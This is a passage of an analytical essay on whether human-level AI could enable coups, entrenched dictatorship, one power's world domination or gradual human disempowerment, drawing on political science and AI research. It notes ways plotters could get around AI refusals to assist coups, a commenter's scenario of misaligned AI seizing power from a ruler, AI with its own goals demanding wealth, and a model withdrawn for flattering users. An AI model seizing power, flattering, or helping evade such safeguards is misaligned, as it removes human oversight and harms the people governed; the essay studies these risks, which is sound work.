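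| Who | What they already control | What they lack | What AI could supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head of government | The legal powers of the state | People willing to carry out illegal orders | Soldiers and officials that obey |
| Military officers | Armed force | The ability to run a country | An administration |
| Company leaders | The most capable AI | Armed force and legal authority | Hidden influence over systems that the state uses |

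Elected leaders already dismantle democracies without AI. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2024. Of these, 27 had been democracies when the process began, and only nine of those 27 still were. Leaders who dismantle a democracy usually weaken courts, the media and elections gradually, and they have to keep the support of enough officials and security chiefs. A leader with obedient AI could move faster and succeed with less of that support.

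Officers who attempt a coup need their own troops to obey and other units to stand aside. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. If one command controlled large numbers of automated units, a handful of officers might no longer need to convince anyone. But AI units loyal to the constitution would be much harder to bluff than human ones, so automation could also defeat a coup that would succeed today.

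Company leaders have the least direct route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a group outside the state could build an automated army from scratch. The group would need so many factories and materials that a functioning government would be unlikely to miss them, unless the technology had become extraordinarily compact. More plausibly, executives would use systems they had sold to the government, or ally with a head of government who had the legal authority but lacked the technology.

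Keeping control of a state looks easier than seizing it. An incumbent can openly replace soldiers and officials with AI over several years, with a budget and a respectable reason. Outsiders have to act against a state that still has its own personnel and AI.

### How dictatorships have ended

Dictators have usually faced the greatest danger from their own associates. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) distinguishes the problem of controlling the masses from the problem of sharing power with the elite. About two-thirds of the dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and Svolik could establish how this happened in 303 cases.

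| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A dictatorship often survives the fall of its dictator. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, another officer from his inner circle, Hosni Mubarak, replaced him, and the same group went on ruling. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) therefore records the ends of regimes separately from the departures of leaders. It defines a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences their policies. By this definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, the Shahs' monarchy and the clerics' theocracy, each with two leaders up to the time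 of the study.

Geddes and colleagues' data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every change of leader as the end of a regime underestimates autocratic stability by about 50 per cent, while counting only transitions to democracy overestimates regimes' survival by 100 per cent.

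So a technology that protected dictators from coups would often have kept one dictator from being replaced by another. That is somewhat reassuring about how it would have affected freedom in the past, but less so about the future. Preliminary evidence from the same data suggests that regimes in which the leader has wide personal discretion are less likely to become democracies when they fall. AI that freed a ruler from depending on generals and party bosses would produce an extreme regime of this kind.

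Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, find that coups account for a shrinking share of the ways autocrats lose power, and popular protest for a growing share. They attribute the decline in coups partly to Western powers' changed priorities after the Cold War. If the trend continues, the ability to suppress crowds will matter more to dictators than Svolik's totals suggest.

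### Which of these dangers AI would reduce

AI could greatly reduce the danger of a coup if it replaced the officers who might carry one out, but the transition would be risky for the ruler. Attempts to weaken an elite can provoke its members to strike while they still can, and generals who expected machines to make them powerless within a few years would have a strong reason to do so. The ruler would also have to trust whoever installed and maintained the systems, so a small technical staff might become as dangerous as the generals had been.

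Quarrels over succession would be harder to remove. If the AI obeyed one particular person, there might be no one with a legitimate claim to command it when that person died. If it obeyed whoever held the office, the office would become much more valuable, and each contender would know that the losers could never challenge the winner. A ruler who could live indefinitely would avoid the problem, and so might one who left an AI in charge. With current lifespans and a human heir, succession would still be the most dangerous moment for a dictatorship.

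In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan supports his view about succession by pointing out that Soviet and Chinese communist rule was very secure under Stalin and Mao, when it was starving millions of people. It softened under successors who were unwilling to keep causing so much suffering. He argues that the Politburo could have prevented the Soviet collapse by considering only hardliners in 1985, when it chose Mikhail Gorbachev. That claim is hard to prove, since a hardliner would have inherited the same economy, but the record under Stalin and Mao does suggest that misery alone seldom brings down a government whose leaders are determined to stay.

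Rulers also make mistakes because their subordinates are afraid to give them bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI analysts would have no careers or families to protect, so they could report failures more honestly than frightened officials. But a ruler who kept rejecting unwelcome reports might end up with a system trained to flatter. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please users. Even an honest adviser would not have stopped a leader like Hitler from rashly declaring war on the United States.

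### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some governments already use AI to control their populations. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China by comparing 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area.

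Officials bought the technology where they expected trouble, which made it harder to establish whether it then reduced unrest. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because protests are more likely on days that are good for being outdoors. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more of the technology, which suggests that the technology helped to reduce unrest.

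MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* reports that the firms that won these contracts also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the following two years than they had before. In this industry, a government's demand for control helped the technology to advance, though many people expect repression to hold back innovation and cause dictatorships to fall behind.

The study is good evidence that AI can help an autocracy deal with crowds, though news reports from a censored country will miss some unrest. It is much weaker evidence for premise 3. Cameras help the police identify protesters, but officers still have to make the arrests, and they can refuse. Facial recognition in the street also does little to stop a plot among generals, the largest danger in Svolik's data.

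### Caplan's estimate

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He offered the figure as a considered guess, to make it easier for others to disagree. He also gave several conditional estimates.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
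| The same technology exists, under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He argues that two things softened earlier regimes, new leaders and the example of freer countries. A regime could hide that example by cutting itself off, as Albania did, but it would then fall behind its neighbours and might eventually lose a war to them. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because there would be no other countries.

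Caplan thought that better surveillance would help to root out dissent but would probably not make a regime last longer, because regimes with committed leaders were already very stable. He saw the main threat as sceptics who hid their doubts and rose through the party. Brain scans might expose such people, genetic selection might prevent their birth, and longer lives for leaders might postpone the succession indefinitely. Replacing human officials with AI could have a similar effect, because the party would have few human members left who could lose faith.

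The conditional estimates suggest that his overall estimate depends more on politics than on technology. Whether people can use genetic screening freely or only under regulation changes the probability by a factor of about three, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250. If a totalitarian world government can exist only when there is one country, his figures imply about a 20 per cent chance that the world unifies. He expected technology to eventually supply what a stable regime needs, so his overall estimate of 5 per cent already includes much of technology's effect.

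Human-level AI is therefore a reason to raise Caplan's estimate mainly if it makes world unification more likely or makes the other technologies arrive sooner. Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop anyone from keeping a monopoly on the breakthrough for long enough. Someone who disagrees with him could reasonably reach a much higher estimate over a far shorter period than a thousand years.

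### Refusals, rivals and the ruler's own AI

Developers could build AI that refuses to help with a coup. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic notes that seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a conscientious soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If such training worked reliably, replacing soldiers with AI could make a coup harder, because an AI need not obey out of fear as a soldier might.

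A small group could get around this safeguard in several ways. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and leaves room for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. A government could also commission its own system, or retrain one whose inner workings it controls. Leaders of coups also rarely describe them as coups. Yoon presented martial law as a defence of the constitution, and an AI that received false reports of an insurrection might help in good faith. Making the AI more suspicious would create the opposite problem, because an AI that overruled an elected government whenever it doubted an order would hold power that nobody had voted to give it.

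Another objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. Courts, opposition parties and rival companies could use it to detect hidden loyalties, expose plans and organise resistance. This objection is a strong reply to fears about exclusive access as long as several groups have systems of similar quality, and some proposed safeguards aim to keep it that way. It is weaker when a head of government commands the only automated army, because the opposition might have equally intelligent advice but no weapons that could stop that army.

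Such a coup is also risky for the would-be ruler. A commenter on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempts one would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. Human guards and officials can betray a dictator, but they can also watch each other and the machines, and a ruler who has replaced them with AI can rely only on other AI to do this.

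The risk of losing power to the AI should deter a cautious person, and it might persuade some governments to keep people in the chain of command for their own safety. It would deter desperate rulers less. Geddes and colleagues found preliminary evidence that dictators who fall along with their regimes are more likely to be punished than those whose regimes outlast them. A ruler who expects prison or death may therefore think untrustworthy AI is worth the risk. If the AI then took power from the ruler, everyone else would still be unable to remove whoever governed them.

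## Whether one power could come to dominate the world

A dictator who has captured one country still faces about two hundred other countries, any of which might invade it, outgrow it or set an example that inspires its people to revolt. The full argument therefore needs premise 4, that human-level AI lets one power dominate the world.

### What domination means

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a machine that stayed in the background and only kept the peace. Even a moral code might qualify if its followers had to favour one another, since holdouts would eventually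 find it in their interest to join. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

A country or group with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control of the world, might never use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and by far the largest economy, yet it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, and with so few bombs it might have failed. People who want the United States to win a race for advanced AI often describe a smaller advantage than Bostrom's. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of "robust military superiority", which could leave other countries independent.

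One power might dominate by getting so far ahead in AI that it could overpower the others before they caught up. It might also dominate if its economy outgrew all the others combined. Or the main powers might agree to set up a common authority, in which case nobody would need a decisive advantage.

### How AI research could speed itself up

A sudden lead would most likely come from AI that speeds up AI research. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress can slow down even when machines do all the research, if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

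Their basic model uses A for algorithmic efficiency, which is high if developers need little computing power to train an AI to a given level. C stands for the AI's capabilities, and Ȧ for the rate at which researchers improve A. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. With the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

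ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how past discoveries directly affect the pace of new ones. The product measures the loop through AI, in which better algorithms raise capabilities, which then speed up discovery. If the sum is 1.2, doubling A multiplies the pace of discovery by about 2.3, so the percentage growth rate of A rises. If the sum is 0.8, doubling A multiplies the pace by 1.74, and the growth rate falls by 13 per cent. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

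The sum can also fall after an acceleration has begun. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even making that one free would only halve the total cost, and progress would then depend on the other. Shortages of data, chips for experiments or human judgement could have a similar effect. Extra revenue from better AI can buy more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly.

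They also think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. This matters for premise 4 because a country could be far ahead in software and still need years to build factories and weapons.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

To compare their model with evidence, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is how much research effort is gained from more capable AI. The third is how much capabilities improve in response to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means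 that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

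This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount if experiments still wait for chips. But the average hides any recent increase. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that is tenfold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. If effort has grown faster than they assumed, the threshold would be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

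In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. The calibration also predates METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration. That report is evidence of faster progress, but not necessarily of progress that would keep accelerating without more staff and chips.

AI companies have published other measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding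 agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. But lines of code and spending measure activity, and a company can greatly increase both without making many more discoveries.

An independent test by METR gave less dramatic results. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and budgets of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to harvest robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. If that continues, AI will speed up each new project at first but leave the difficult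 discoveries to people.

### How large the leads are now

No company or country has a lead today that looks decisive. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. Every model that topped its index in that period was American, but the lead passed between companies, including OpenAI and Google. China also manufactures far more than the United States, nearly a third of the world's total. That would be a great advantage if dominance depended on building the most robots and power stations.

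These figures are a poor guide to what would happen if progress accelerated. If AI research became ten times faster in the leading country seven months before it did anywhere else, the leader would make almost six years of progress, at the old speed, in those seven months. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that a small gap in technical skill between companies could become a large gap in power. The six-year estimate assumes that other countries learn nothing from the leader. If they could copy its discoveries within weeks, the gap would stay small however fast everyone moved.

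Many people expect copying and competition to prevent a decisive lead. They argue that large technological jumps are rare, that no single project is likely to out-invent the rest of the world, and that weaker powers would form coalitions against a leader. Daniel Kokotajlo summarises and disputes this view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a fairly modest gap can be enough. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, thanks to better sensors, guided weapons and aircraft. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its weapons, while a country with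 a new lead in AI would have to turn it into equipment before anyone caught up.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also come to dominate without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than other countries' economies. Suppose a country with 25 per cent of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. If world output starts at 100, after ten years the country produces 25 × 1.3¹⁰, or about 345, and everyone else produces 75 × 1.03¹⁰, or about 101. The country then has about 77 per cent of world output. These growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on how well the others keep up.

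| Yearly growth in the rest of the world | Leader's share after ten years |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | 77% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 3% for three years, then 30% | 40% |

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which then produce more output. Growth could then keep getting faster, although he notes that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed it up much. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so output that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k is a constant.

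If two isolated countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.1, their outputs after four periods are 10 and about 1.7. The larger country's share of total output has then risen from 67 to 86 per cent. After 4.9 periods it is 98 per cent, though both countries follow the same growth rule. The formula gives the larger country infinite output at five periods, which is impossible, so it can describe only growth before some physical limit.

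Trade changes this result, because countries that trade grow together as a bloc. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and the countries producing the other 75 per cent traded freely without it, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its partners. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson also thinks the United States might reach about 70 per cent alone if its lead in AI helped it as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain, whose share rose eightfold. However, Britain took generations to gain that share, and other countries then copied its machines.

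No country is self-sufficient. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and replacing them would be slow and expensive. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, the leading country's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly. A country that could withstand such a break might instead negotiate very good trade terms or separate from its rivals gradually.

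Davidson takes the objection that rivals would copy the leader more seriously than the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved American training methods to build its R1 model. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. After human-level AI, American companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, leaving Germany with both the robots and the knowledge. A government could forbid such sales, but it would have to overrule its companies and make its people poorer in the short run.

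A commenter on the post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the project. The commenter argues that even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good argument about research secrets, but it doesn't apply to robots that customers can take apart.

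Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop them copying its technology. He thinks a bloc of allies that wanted to exclude authoritarian countries might make that effort. A small group that had staged a coup might also make it, because obedient AI throughout the government and the economy would let the group block any sale it disliked. A captured state may therefore be better able to pursue dominance than a free one, which connects Premises 3 and 4.

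The members of a bloc that tried this would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal powers can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, and a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

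Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would be far richer than everyone who stayed behind. Other countries would have strong reason to prevent this. If each took energy in proportion to its economy, a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the energy, so its share would not grow.

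A company would find it much harder to dominate the world. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's machines and factories doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion of them in nine months. Davidson estimates that just after human-level AI, doubling would take about a year. The same growth would then take about nine years, giving a government plenty of time to intervene. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if software had already improved explosively.

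### The case for slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity did, profoundly but gradually. Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their 2025 essay of the same name, divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the full effects take decades. On this view, other countries would have plenty of time to respond to a country that took the lead.

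Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument later in 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, citing air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though its drawbacks are obvious to everyone. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In law and scientific research, competition is so intense that rivals may use AI mainly to keep up with each other, with little benefit to anyone else. Derek Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay, adds that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, although their jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation.

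Self-improving AI would not by itself change their conclusion. Many limits on AI's power come from regulation, institutions and the physical world, and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, though, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their critics doubt that the limit is so close to human ability. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there was little reason to think they were near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that a trained team with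 simple software already gets most of what the available data can offer. A 2026 essay, *AI is not normal technology*, challenges both predictions again with another year of evidence.

Slow adoption of AI is a stronger objection to the idea that one power could outgrow the rest of the world than to the idea that it could gain a sudden technological lead. For an economy to adopt AI, millions of organisations have to change how they work. An AI company can use its own systems as soon as they are ready, as the rise in spending by OpenAI's researchers suggests. If other countries adopt AI slowly, one determined government that adopts it quickly might even get far ahead of them. But armies are slow to change too, and a democracy may not let its companies build as fast as they want. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects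 in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether nuclear weapons would stop a leader

North Korea has a tiny economy, yet it can deter an invasion by the United States because a few nuclear warheads could kill millions of people. Russia or China could deter a country with 90 per cent of world output in the same way. That country would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons first and intercept the rest to conquer either of them safely.

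Both tasks require extraordinary reliability. Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which the defenders reportedly intercepted. That was a success against conventional weapons, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the other 1 per cent could have destroyed three cities. In a surprise attack on a country with 100 warheads, an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each warhead, and it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions.

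The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI might make them more vulnerable still by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by sabotaging the systems that control them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025), doubt that AI would give an attacker enough confidence to strike, partly because the other side can use decoys, move its weapons and build more. Their argument is persuasive when the two sides have similar technology, but weaker if the leader is decades ahead.

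Nuclear weapons also do less to prevent a country from outgrowing its rivals. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's factories or spacecraft launches. The leading country could stay at peace while its rivals grew relatively weaker, until it had working defences against their nuclear weapons. Rivals who expected this might sabotage or attack its data centres while their weapons still gave them some protection, so a race for dominance could end in a catastrophic war that nobody wins.

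### Domination by agreement

Countries might instead accept a common authority because they could not otherwise stop arms races or a destructive scramble for space. Bostrom thought that support for this could grow gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe, since both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars. He considered it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. More recent history supports this less, as the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

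An agreement between governments is the least violent way to unite the world. It seems unlikely to create a dictatorship at the start, because governments that still had their own armies would demand vetoes, divided powers or a right to leave. The danger would come later, if the world authority they created acquired the only effective military force and replaced its human soldiers and officials with AI. A group that seized control of that authority would then have no foreign rivals to fear.

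## Whether liberal institutions would survive human-level AI

Premise 5 holds that a liberal order could survive the arrival of human-level AI. This is doubtful if rulers have shared power mainly because they needed ordinary people as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, since AI could end that need. Free societies could then disappear even if nobody staged a coup or conquered the world.

### Why rulers shared power

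States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the past two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. Some Greek cities were fairly democratic for a couple of hundred years before democracy died out there. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the normal form of government again, partly because automation could make labour less valuable and give elites less reason to accept democracy.

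*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites gave other people the vote. Leaders could raise mass armies more easily if they offered political rights in return, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers demanded a say. Industrial employers needed educated workers, who gained bargaining power. As countries grew richer, the gap between rich and poor often narrowed and wealth became easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to tax them. Human-level AI could weaken or reverse all these pressures.

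Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of what rulers have to fear, since strikes, crowds and mutinies can also topple a government. Earl Grey, the prime minister who reformed Britain's elections in 1832, reportedly said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

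Democracy may survive without the conditions that created it. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still a democracy. Many other democracies have ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote. India introduced universal suffrage when most of its adults could not read. These cases suggest that neither a mass army nor an educated workforce is essential to democracy. But all these countries still needed their people for most kinds of work, so none of them shows what would happen in a state that did not need its people.

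### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved slowly and nobody tried to seize power. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper argues that the systems' need for human work and thought, though less visible, may matter more. Making each AI do what its user wants would not solve the problem, because every user could have good reasons to replace people.

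In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. A company that let AI make its decisions could outcompete one that waited for human approval, so even reluctant managers would have to do the same. As wages shrank, more of the economy would serve the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves. People might not notice at first, because they could be getting richer. If consumer spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, its share would fall from 70 per cent to 1.4 per cent. In a worse case, AI would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

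Until now, an ideology has needed human followers to spread it, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI that writes, recommends and discusses ideas could keep a harmful ideology going without human followers. Alternatively, human culture might flourish but become marginal. Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence within the states they live in.

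In government, politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Elections would continue, but voters and even politicians would have little influence over the decisions. Even without a dictator, the country would no longer be a liberal order, because people could not really replace its policies. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if citizens tried to correct the economy by having the state tax AI and pay everyone an income, they would become more dependent on the state just as it became less dependent on them.

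In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared this to the decline of aristocrats and kings. Aristocrats saw a huge new source of wealth appear but mostly did not share in it, and kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. A ruling class can thus lose its position without a sudden defeat. But other humans gained from that decline, and many of them wanted more freedom.

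Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. He argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, argue about it and organise. He expects that serious conflict could begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people also respond to what they expect to happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and coordinate, and answers that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that resistance could change the outcome, and local opposition has already helped cancel American data centre projects. Resistance would have to come early, however, because people can strike or refuse to serve only while somebody needs them. It could also backfire if frightened voters turned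 to an authoritarian government for protection.

### What markets and elections could still do

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think this pessimism underestimates liberal institutions. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they compare it to Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Marx identified real dangers, including pressure on wages and concentrated wealth, but liberal countries responded with welfare states, and wages are now far higher than in his time. The comparison is not fully reassuring, though, because human-level AI might remove the leverage that workers had when they won those reforms. They could strike, and their governments needed them in factories and armies.

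Goldstein and Salib's case for markets starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that nobody can collect all the knowledge an economy needs. Much of it is tacit, meaning people cannot easily put it into words. Someone may not know how much she values a shorter commute until she sees what a flat near her office costs. Prices make people choose, and their choices reveal what they know and want. AI could process far more data than Soviet planners could, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could obtain this knowledge without a market. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, the knowledge does not exist until people face prices and choose.

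This argument could weaken, because an AI that had observed someone for years might predict her choices well. Goldstein and Salib also rely on a standard result in economics that a competitive market without failures such as monopoly or pollution leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Even a perfect planner could therefore only match the market, perhaps at a lower cost. This is a good reason to keep markets, but it does not show that political freedom would survive, because a dictator can also run a market economy.

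Elections let people correct mistakes. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and dismiss the government, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept defeat because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib think elections could become more valuable in the far future, since governments will face more uncertainty and a bad ruler might otherwise stay in power for much longer. They do not address the problem that if AI squeezed decades of change into a single term of office, voters might get their chance only after a mistake had become irreversible.

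They are less confident in the older argument that large electorates make accurate decisions. If 1,001 voters each have an independent 51 per cent chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority has about a 74 per cent chance. Better technology could make individuals so accurate that voting adds little. And if all the voters repeated the opinion of the same AI adviser, the majority would be no more likely to be right than a single voter.

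Democracy can also prevent conflict between rich and poor. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor can threaten revolt, and the rich would rather pay higher taxes than risk it. But the poor know that the rich may cancel the payments once the danger passes. Extending the vote makes the promise of payments credible, because future majorities can keep the taxes in place, and withdrawing the vote takes either broad agreement or a coup. Human-level AI could weaken this bargain, since automated police could make revolt less dangerous to the rich and obedient AI could make a coup easier.

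Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might also make powerful weapons cheap, so that rulers would have more to fear from ordinary citizens. They add that AI systems with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth, which would give rulers another group to bargain with. But a government afraid of home-made weapons would have a strong excuse for surveillance, and AI systems that rebelled would not necessarily fight for human voters.

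### Why a majority is expensive to buy

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why democratic leaders provide more public goods. The selectorate is everybody with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy and small in a monarchy. An autocracy may have a large selectorate, since millions can vote in its elections, but its leader needs only a small coalition.

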